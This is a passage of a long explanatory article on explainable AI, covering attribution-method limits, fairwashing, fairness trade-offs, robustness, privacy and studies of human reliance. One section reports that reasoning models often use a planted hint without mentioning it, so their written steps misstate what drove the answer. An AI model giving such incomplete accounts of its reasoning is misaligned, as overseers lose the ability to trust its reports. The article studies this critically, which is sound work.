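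If income is a model's only input, completeness fixes income's score at the output minus the average, which here is 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points. Two models can both give this applicant a risk of 12% and average 7% over all applicants, even though the risk falls in one and rises in the other as income increases slightly above hers. The averages can still match because the models also differ at much higher and lower incomes. Income scores +5 in both models, so the applicant cannot tell from the score whether a slightly higher income would lower or raise her predicted risk.

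Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the score to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let sensitivity and specificity be the test's chances of being right about each behaviour, in the worst case over all models that fit it. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the user cannot count on the score to add anything. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, which is why the theorem applies to it.

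Worst cases may be rare in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then checked whether the scores predicted the effect of small changes to an input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets because they measure how the model behaves near the input. No method did well on images.

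Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and recording the output. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether altering ten pixels by 5% could move the output by more than 1%, and the output can change no faster than a known rate. About 20,000 queries would detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. With a single input, the paper's formula gives a 92% detection rate after five queries, so a bank could answer the applicant's question about income almost immediately.

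### Explanations made to mislead

LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial cases, many of which look nothing like real applicants. A lender that wants to hide discrimination could exploit this. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) showed that a model can discriminate against real people but not in the artificial cases, so the explanations can fail to reveal the discrimination.

The paper began with models that decided purely by race or sex, on three datasets about crime and credit. Before the models were disguised, the explanations ranked race or sex as the most important input. Afterwards, LIME ranked an irrelevant input first in 91% to 100% of cases, and SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive input first in 67% to 100% of cases. Deceiving SHAP also changed some decisions, and the disguised models made the same decision as the originals for only 75% to 91% of real people. The disguise does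 not remove the discrimination, so an auditor who compares refusal rates for real men and women with similar finances could still find it, if the lender gives her the true records.

A dishonest company can also leave its model alone and present a more flattering account of it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing*, defining it as promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They searched for short lists of rules that imitated an unfair model but treated two groups more equally. On census data about income, the model's rate of favourable predictions differed between men and women by 13 percentage points. The best list of rules agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases, but its gap was only 5.8 points. Rules can therefore agree with a model in most cases and still hide much of its unfairness, because that unfairness can lie in the cases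 where they differ.

Explaining one decision at a time made the deception even easier. For every rejected woman Aïvodji and colleagues examined in the census data, they found rules that gave her the same answer as the model and showed no gap among people similar to her. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found that misleading rules written for one group of people also worked for new cases, and even for other models. They concluded that the deception would be hard to detect.

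An explanation can also mislead without containing anything false. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, and there are usually several such changes. On the scorecard, either a longer time in the job or a clean payment record would have got the applicant her loan. If one of the possible changes involved her marital status, the lender could truthfully mention a different one instead. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that this choice makes it easy to leave out sensitive attributes, and reports that no known method can rule out fairwashing in general.

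### The written reasoning of language models

The steps that many language models write before their final answer may be an incomplete explanation of it. The model generates these steps as text, just as it generates the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that they include everything that affected the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written steps leave out something that influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in favour of one option, such as a remark that a professor prefers it. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the hint, its written steps are incomplete. Anthropic's researchers ran this kind of test in 2025 and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it.

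Answers also vary by chance, so the researchers have to repeat both versions of the question. The test covers only the causes that someone thought to plant, so a model might mention the professor and omit another cause. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications could use the same design. It could submit each application many times under both a man's name and a woman's name, then compare the recommendations. A consistent difference would mean that the name affected the recommendations, whatever reasons the model gave.

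Looking inside the model avoids relying on its own account, but the results need testing too. Several groups have applied the idea behind Adebayo's experiments to sparse autoencoders, the networks that break a language model's internal activity into features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random parameters. In many settings, the features scored about as high on an automatic rating of how understandable they were as features from trained models did. *SAEBench* (2025) also found only a small difference in that rating, but the features from a trained model did significantly better on most tests that used labelled examples.

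In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four designs of autoencoder on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. They then tested autoencoders on real language models, keeping parts of some autoencoders random. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For making targeted changes to the language model, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

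One of the handicapped versions is less random than it sounds. In that version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. The results therefore do not show that trained features are worthless, but a good score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the language model's own concepts.

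OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature is supported by stronger evidence than a rating, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour by adjusting the feature. But that experiment did not establish that the label describes the feature fully or accurately.

### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. One argument for this is that if a short list of rules always agreed with the black box, the bank could use the rules alone. If the rules agree only 90.8% of the time, the explanation is wrong for about one person in eleven.

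Rudin and Carlson (2019) argue in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that simple models need not predict less well than complex ones. In many fields, they write, almost all methods perform about equally, and one can nearly always find a model that is both accurate and interpretable. One of their examples is a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes. Among everyone else, it predicts no arrest for people aged 26 or over, and bases its prediction for younger people on their prior crimes and juvenile record.

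The models that Krishna and colleagues trained for their study of disagreement happen to support Rudin's argument. On the COMPAS data, the models had to predict how the COMPAS tool rates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The German data concern credit risk.

| Model | Accuracy on COMPAS ratings | Accuracy on German credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
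| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The German test set had only 200 people, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Even so, the complex models did not perform noticeably better than a weighted sum. The datasets are small tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as a person's age or number of previous offences. Many decisions about credit and bail use data in this form.

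Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text. A single pixel has no fixed meaning. Rudin and Carlson show that a weighted sum of pixels can tell a handwritten zero from a one, but they accept that deep learning leads in computer vision. No scorecard can replace a chatbot, but Rudin's advice can still guide how a bank uses a language model. The bank might use the model to extract the applicant's income and employment dates from her documents, which a clerk can check against the originals, and leave the decision to a scorecard.

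Interpretable models also have limits. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, observe that a complete explanation of even an accurate interpretable model would usually be too much for a person to take in. Another scorecard, equally accurate, might have refused different people for different reasons, so the bank may still have to defend its choice. But the reasons the bank gives the applicant will be the ones that produced her estimate. Rudin's position seems right as a default for decisions based on a small table of facts, and a lender that wants a black box should have to show what the extra complexity gains.

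### Finding leads and checking them

Defenders of post-hoc methods often claim less than critics suppose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals that engineers use together with debugging and validation. It also proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can still agree on the wrong reason for an output.

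The most defensible claim is that explanations help people form hypotheses, because a hypothesis only has to be worth checking. The scores for the Indian office building led analysts to check a calendar. If the scores had been wrong, the analysts would have wasted an afternoon.

Debugging is a more demanding use. A map that looks the same for a trained and a random network cannot help an engineer find out what the network learned. There is better evidence for tracing an error to particular training examples, from Koh and Liang's test with a planted fault. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark can edit the watermark out of the picture and run the classifier again.

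A dishonest developer can easily make an unfair model produce a clean LIME or SHAP explanation, so such an explanation doesn't prove that a model treats people fairly. A SHAP score also doesn't show what an applicant should change. To show the applicant what would have helped, the bank can enter two more years in her job, run the model again and send her the new estimate.

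## Can one system be explainable, robust and fair at once?

NIST warns that the qualities on official lists for trustworthy AI can conflict, so a bank that works on each of them may not end up with a model that has them all. Some conflicts follow from arithmetic, so no engineer can remove them. Others are side effects of particular methods, and researchers have already reduced several of these.

### Two kinds of robustness

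A robust model keeps performing well when its inputs change. The change may be natural, as when more self-employed people start applying for loans, or deliberate, as when a broker discovers that adding ten euros to an applicant's stated income turns a refusal into a loan. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) calls robustness to natural changes "reliability" and robustness to deliberate ones "resilience", and notes that researchers often confuse the two when measuring them.

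Most research on deliberate changes concerns images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, defines it as the worst input close to the real one:

x† = the input within distance r of x that maximises L(x†, y)

Here L is the loss and y is the correct answer. In a common test, r is set so that an attacker can change each pixel by about 3% of its brightness range, a change people hardly notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers compute such inputs during training and teach the model to answer them correctly.

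### Three measures of fairness

Suppose the bank refuses everyone whom its model marks as high risk. For any group of applicants, we can calculate three rates:

- The predictive value (PPV) is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would have repaid but get refused.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who would have defaulted but get a loan.

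Each rate gives a measure of fairness, which the bank meets if the rate is the same for every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal predictive values "predictive parity" and equal false positive and false negative rates "error rate balance". She proved that a model generally cannot meet all three measures when the groups have different base rates, that is, when a larger share of one group would default.

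The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate. As shares of the whole group, the defaulters whom the bank refuses make up p(1 − FNR), and the repayers whom it refuses make up (1 − p)FPR. The predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of the two, so

(1 − p)FPR / [p(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging this gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

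If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the base rate p is the only term on the right-hand side of the equation that can differ. Groups with different base rates must therefore have different false positive rates, unless the model never refuses anyone who would have repaid.

For example, take two groups of 2,000 applicants with a predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both.

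| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 1,000 (base rate 0.5) | 400 (base rate 0.2) |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 700 | 280 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 175 | 70 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 175 of 1,000, or 17.5% | 70 of 1,600, or about 4.4% |

Borrowers who would repay are four times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B. The bank can close this gap only by creating a different one between the groups. If it lowers group A's false positive rate to 4.4% and keeps the predictive value at 80%, it must lend to 82.5% of that group's defaulters. If it instead raises group B's false positive rate to 17.5% and keeps the false negative rate at 30%, half the people it refuses in group B would have repaid.

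Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result for risk scores. When two groups default at different rates, a score that indicates the same risk in both groups generally can't also have the same average across the groups for both repayers and defaulters.

### What an explanation of the gap can settle

An explanation can show where the 13-point gap comes from. If we put group B's base rate into group A's equation and leave the other two rates alone, 17.5% becomes 4.4%, so the difference in base rates accounts for the whole gap. Retraining the model therefore won't remove the gap as long as the bank keeps the other two rates equal across the groups.

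The explanation doesn't establish which measure should be equal. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) links the choice to people's positions. Predictive value tends to matter more to the decision-maker, who wants a "high risk" label to mean the same thing for everyone. Error rates may matter more to applicants, because someone who would repay wants to know how likely she is to be refused anyway. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the equation supports this view because it gives none of the three rates priority.

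The equation also doesn't explain why the base rates differ. One group may default more often because its wages are lower or because the bank charged it higher interest. The bank can only estimate the false positive rate, since the people it refused have no repayment record.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the ratings of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants roughly equally often, but in different ways. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23.5% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated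 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. The companion article by Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives figures of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. The article originally called these the rates of mistakes, but they match the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, found that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both races, and concluded that ProPublica had not shown the tool to be biased.

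Chouldechova showed that both sets of figures could be right. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a tool with equal predictive values must have unequal error rates. The error rates still differed at the higher cutoff that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

Her equation also shows how much of the gap the base rates explain. With her base rates and ProPublica's other figures, it gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, close to the reported ones. Changing one group's base rate to match the other's closes 15 or 17 points of the 21-point gap, depending on which group's rate we change. The rest comes from the lower false negative rate for Black defendants, partly offset by the score's slightly higher predictive value for them. This calculation holds the other rates fixed, but a real change in base rates would probably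 alter them too.

The gap in false positive rates matters when a rating affects punishment. Chouldechova proved that if "high risk" defendants receive a longer sentence, the average sentences of non-reoffenders in two groups differ by the extra time multiplied by that gap. If the rating added ten months, Black non-reoffenders would serve about two months more on average than white non-reoffenders. Balancing the overall rates might not prevent this. In an earlier version of her paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), she warns that differences can remain among people with similar criminal records.

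Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's data also contained a processing error, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values, and would therefore change the split calculated above, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. More seriously, the data record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates is due to policing, and the size of that part cannot be calculated from these data.

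Flores and colleagues were right that unequal error rates do not prove that a score means different things for different races. But those rates still reflect a real burden on people who did not reoffend. Whether to call that burden bias depends on which measure one thinks a court should equalise.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Robustness and accuracy have been proved to conflict only for some kinds of data. Suppose one reliable fact about applicants predicts default with 90% accuracy, and adding a hundred weak clues from the application form raises accuracy to 95%. If a broker can shift every clue slightly, a model that uses the clues may do far worse than 90% on the broker's clients. The bank then has to choose between a model that is 95% accurate on honest forms and one that is 90% accurate on all forms. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits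 Tsipras and colleagues with proving that such a conflict can be inherent in the data, and Ilyas and colleagues with tracing it to inputs that are useful for prediction but easy to alter.

The measured trade-off varies widely. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are datasets of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

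| Dataset and attack | Robust models | Average accuracy on normal images | Average accuracy under attack | Average loss on normal images against an ordinary model of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, limit on each pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
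| ImageNet, limit on each pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Only two robust models did better on normal images than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. Bunzel had to use a related design for about half the comparisons, but the losses were similar in size when he left those comparisons out. The losses have shrunk over the years, but the newest robust models in his data, from 2023 and 2024, were still more than 6 points behind the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 and more than 13 behind on ImageNet.

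Recent improvements are small. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a new training method that beat the previous best by about 0.5 points of accuracy on normal images and 0.3 under attack. Training the previous method against a stronger attack raised its accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points and lowered its accuracy on normal images by 4.5. Nobody has yet found a way to avoid such a loss on photographs, but these results don't prove that it is unavoidable, since people recognise photographs accurately despite tiny changes to the pixels. A bank shouldn't assume the same losses for its tables of income and debts.

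### Robustness and the quality of explanations

Adversarial training often makes saliency maps easier to read. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. If an attacker may change each input by up to a small amount r, the worst-case loss is approximately

L(x, y) + r × (|∂L/∂x₁| + … + |∂L/∂xₙ|)

Training against the attacker therefore penalises the absolute values of the slopes, much as LIME's penalty pushes small slopes to zero. Fewer pixels keep a noticeable slope, so the map has fewer bright spots.

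A cleaner saliency map isn't necessarily a better explanation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made maps more stable when the input changed slightly, but could make them change noticeably under disturbances that left the prediction the same. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map may still highlight a misleading region. In *TriGuard* (2025), the instability of a model's explanations did not correlate with its error under attack, so a developer has to test explanation stability and robustness to attack separately.

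Interpretable models can be fragile. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that changing a few facts about each person can greatly increase the errors of a short list of if-then rules, unless one outcome is much rarer than the other. If each rule tests a single fact, changing one fact about each person is enough.

The scorecard is an example of this, since deleting the missed payment gets the applicant her loan. The proof treats any change of answer as a failure, but a missed payment is a good reason for one. The bank's best protection here is to check the payment record rather than make the model less sensitive to it.

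### Explanations that are worse for some groups

A post-hoc explanation can be less accurate for one group than for another, even if the model's predictions are fair. Researchers measure this accuracy by fidelity, which is how closely a simple imitation of the model agrees with the model. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) defines one measure of inequality as the largest difference between any group's fidelity and the average.

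*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found differences of up to 7% between groups on four datasets. If an imitation agreed with the bank's model for 92% of men and 85% of women, it would differ from the model almost twice as often for women as for men. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) tested six explanation methods on three datasets and found that such disparities were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear.

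This conflict comes from using an imitation, so a bank that uses a scorecard avoids it, though its decisions may still be unfair.

### Explanations and privacy

An explanation can help an attacker find out whether a particular person's record was used to train a model, which is called a membership inference attack. If the bank had trained a model only on people in financial difficulty, just revealing that someone's record was used would be damaging. *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, reports that the attribution scores of people inside and outside the training data can vary by different amounts, and an attacker can use that difference to tell them apart. According to *DeepLeak* (2026), explanations made by altering inputs resist these attacks better but are lower in quality.

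The evidence on the privacy of interpretable models is mixed. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study by Naretto and colleagues in which the attacks worked better on decision trees and simple imitations than on black boxes. Hsu and colleagues proved that a tree with few branches can contain only a little information about its training data. Both can be right, because the limit they proved rises with the size of the tree, so larger trees may contain more.

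Differential privacy offers a guarantee against such leaks. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one person's record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are close to zero, adding or removing one person's record hardly changes which model the bank is likely to get. Cresswell notes that no later processing can weaken this guarantee. The bank could therefore publish any number of explanations calculated from the finished model without the training records, so explanation and privacy are compatible in principle.

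The standard training method for this guarantee limits each record's influence and then adds random noise. The limit mostly affects records that the model fits badly. These often belong to small groups, so accuracy can fall most for those groups. Cresswell also cites Saifullah and colleagues, who found that this training made explanations much less faithful for many models and types of data.

A less demanding defence is to train the model so that its explanations reveal less. *TIER* (2026) did this on five datasets with seven explanation methods, and made attacks less successful while largely preserving accuracy and fidelity. But it defends against a known type of attack, whereas differential privacy also protects against attacks not yet invented.

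### Measuring several qualities on one system

Cresswell looked at every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty estimation, and for each pair found documented cases where pursuing either one harmed the other. He concludes that these conflicts are pervasive. But he deliberately searched for harm and left out the benefits, so his review can't show how often conflicts occur or how large they usually are.

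Experiments that measure several qualities together are better evidence. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) ran more than 700 combinations of defences on one small image classifier, ignoring changes of less than 2%. Of the 15 pairs they compared with earlier findings, eight conflicted, including all six that contained a defence against adversarial examples. In one of those six, adversarial training made explanations less accurate. Explanations were compatible with differential privacy, contrary to Saifullah and colleagues' findings, but results from one small classifier can't settle that disagreement.

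The effect of a defence also depended on when developers applied it. Removing outliers from the training data made explanations worse, while repairing the finished model did not. Removing outliers before adversarial training improved both defences. None of the 15 pairs included a method for improving fairness.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) did include fairness, in a simulation of hospital readmissions. Age affected the outcome legitimately through laboratory results and unfairly through the type of insurance. A standard fairness penalty weakened both paths and reduced accuracy and explainability. Adding noise to every input improved fairness as a side effect, but it reduced accuracy and still let an attacker infer patients' insurance. A model that used a causal graph to drop the unfair and irrelevant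 inputs scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A model with only partial causal knowledge did better in a hospital absent from the training data.

The simulation shows that removing one bad input can serve several aims. Its explainability score favours the causal model because it measures the share of the prediction that comes from causally justified inputs, and that model uses no others. Its fairness score measures how little the prediction depends on insurance, not error rates, so the conflict Chouldechova identified remains. Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a stylised proof of concept and accept that causal methods can't resolve disagreements about values.

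### Choosing among equally accurate models

Some qualities support one another. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports that explanations can make fairness audits easier, and that some fairness constraints produce simpler models. Rudin's argument about tables of facts suggests that simpler models need not be less accurate.

A bank can also make its model fairer with little loss of accuracy by choosing among the models that fit its data about equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) found that deliberately searching this set gives a much fairer model than picking an accurate one at random. Hsu and colleagues add that a bank can keep several of these models in reserve and switch when someone learns to manipulate the current one. Publishing them all would be a mistake, because each extra model helps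 an attacker reconstruct the training data.

*The Rashomon Set Has It All* examines whether such a search could also replace special training for fairness, stability and robustness. According to Hsu and colleagues' summary, for each quality the set contains decision trees that do as well as models trained specifically for it. But the study evaluated each quality separately, so the fairest tree and the most robust tree may be different. A bank that wants both qualities would have to choose one of the three fairness measures, then test every candidate for both fairness and robustness.

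## Do explanations help people rely on AI only when they should?

Even a carefully chosen model makes mistakes, so a bank may ask a loan officer to review the model's recommendations and overrule the bad ones. An explanation is supposed to help her spot them. To test this, researchers ask people how much they trust the system, record how often they follow its advice, or measure how often their final decisions are right. One of these measures can rise while another falls, yet researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

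Suppose the officer either approves or refuses each loan. She follows the model 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the model is right in 80% of cases, she decides correctly in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80% of cases. Now suppose explanations lead her to follow 95% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice. Her accuracy rises to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 25 = 81%, although she catches fewer of the model's errors. If the model were right only half the time, the same change would lower her accuracy from 65% to 60%.

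A study can therefore find that explanations improve decisions when people are only deferring more to a good model. To rule this out, the study has to report responses to right and wrong advice separately. Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance, and rejecting right advice underreliance.

### Explanations and reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and its users' trust, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. They call this correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. "Weak" is the better word, because it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

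The results also varied between studies, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. The true correlation could be close to zero in one setting and about 0.37 in another, based on the spread that Atf and Lewis report. They give no separate figures for fields such as medicine or finance, so a bank cannot tell where in that range its staff would fall.

A correlation with reported trust doesn't show that people act on their trust, that the system deserves it, or that decisions improve. It may not show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may think better of its explanations. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested flawed reasoning written by language models, found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. They could miss an error in the reasoning and report high trust.

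An explanation can also raise people's confidence partway through a single decision without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps. They got 37.0% right working alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after seeing an explanation of that answer. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

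### Experiments with language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence on how people respond to right and wrong answers. In the study, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers. They saw responses from an invented language model called Theta, and half of the responses were wrong. Some responses included a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The last column below averages people's accuracy over right and wrong responses.

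| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the justification 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so they apparently could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. For wrong answers without sources, an explanation cut the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

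Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, and with 83.3% of those that came with a consistent one. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

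A loan officer may also know something that the model doesn't, such as what an applicant told her in an interview. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this situation with 752 people who played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and a language model saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, which mattered more than either of the other two. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

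In the second half, participants who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time. Those who also saw brief reasoning agreed 81.3% of the time, and those who saw long reasoning 81.7%. All three groups decided more accurately with the personality rating, but accuracy improved less with reasoning (16.2 points if brief, 15.0 if long) than without it (18.2 points). These differences are small but troubling, because participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's and knew exactly what the AI was missing.

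Other results are more favourable to explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers judged 53.8% of them correctly. Those who also read the model's full written reasoning judged 60.4% correctly, as did those who read arguments both for and against each answer. The paper's figures imply that readers of the full reasoning accepted 76% of right answers and about 55% of wrong ones, while those who read both sides accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones.

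The abstract's claim that written reasoning is "persuasive but not informative" is stronger than these numbers support. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who read the reasoning accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often and wrong answers only about 2 points more often. But each group had just 25 people, who judged eight problems each, so chance could account for much of the difference between groups. The experiment suggests that arguments on both sides are worth testing in a larger trial.

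The best result for explanations comes from a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while people who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, above the AI's own 60%. Those who saw explanations followed more of the AI's right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%), whereas simply deferring to the AI more often would have led them to correct fewer.

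Explanations had no such effect on the visual puzzles, where people with a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of its errors. One likely reason is that an LSAT question gives readers everything they need to check a verbal argument, while for a visual puzzle they have to match the description of a pattern to the picture. Each group had only 20 people, so the LSAT result needs to be replicated before anyone builds a system based on it.

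### Clinicians and a biased model

The people in those experiments had no professional expertise in the task. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

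The researchers used an ordinary model and models they had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians saw only the predictions, and the other half also saw a saliency heatmap of the X-ray.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
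| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps made a difference of 2.3 points before rounding, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but they clearly did not undo the harm. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, Malcom and Smith write that some heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this evidence of bias, the clinicians had to realise that the bright area was bone, that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, and that the prediction was therefore suspect.

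### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had mostly reported benefits from explanations when the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people using the AI about 75%, which is worse than if they had always followed it.

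Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer LSAT questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone helped by the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the answer, and for the LSAT questions it was an argument of up to two sentences, written by a person.

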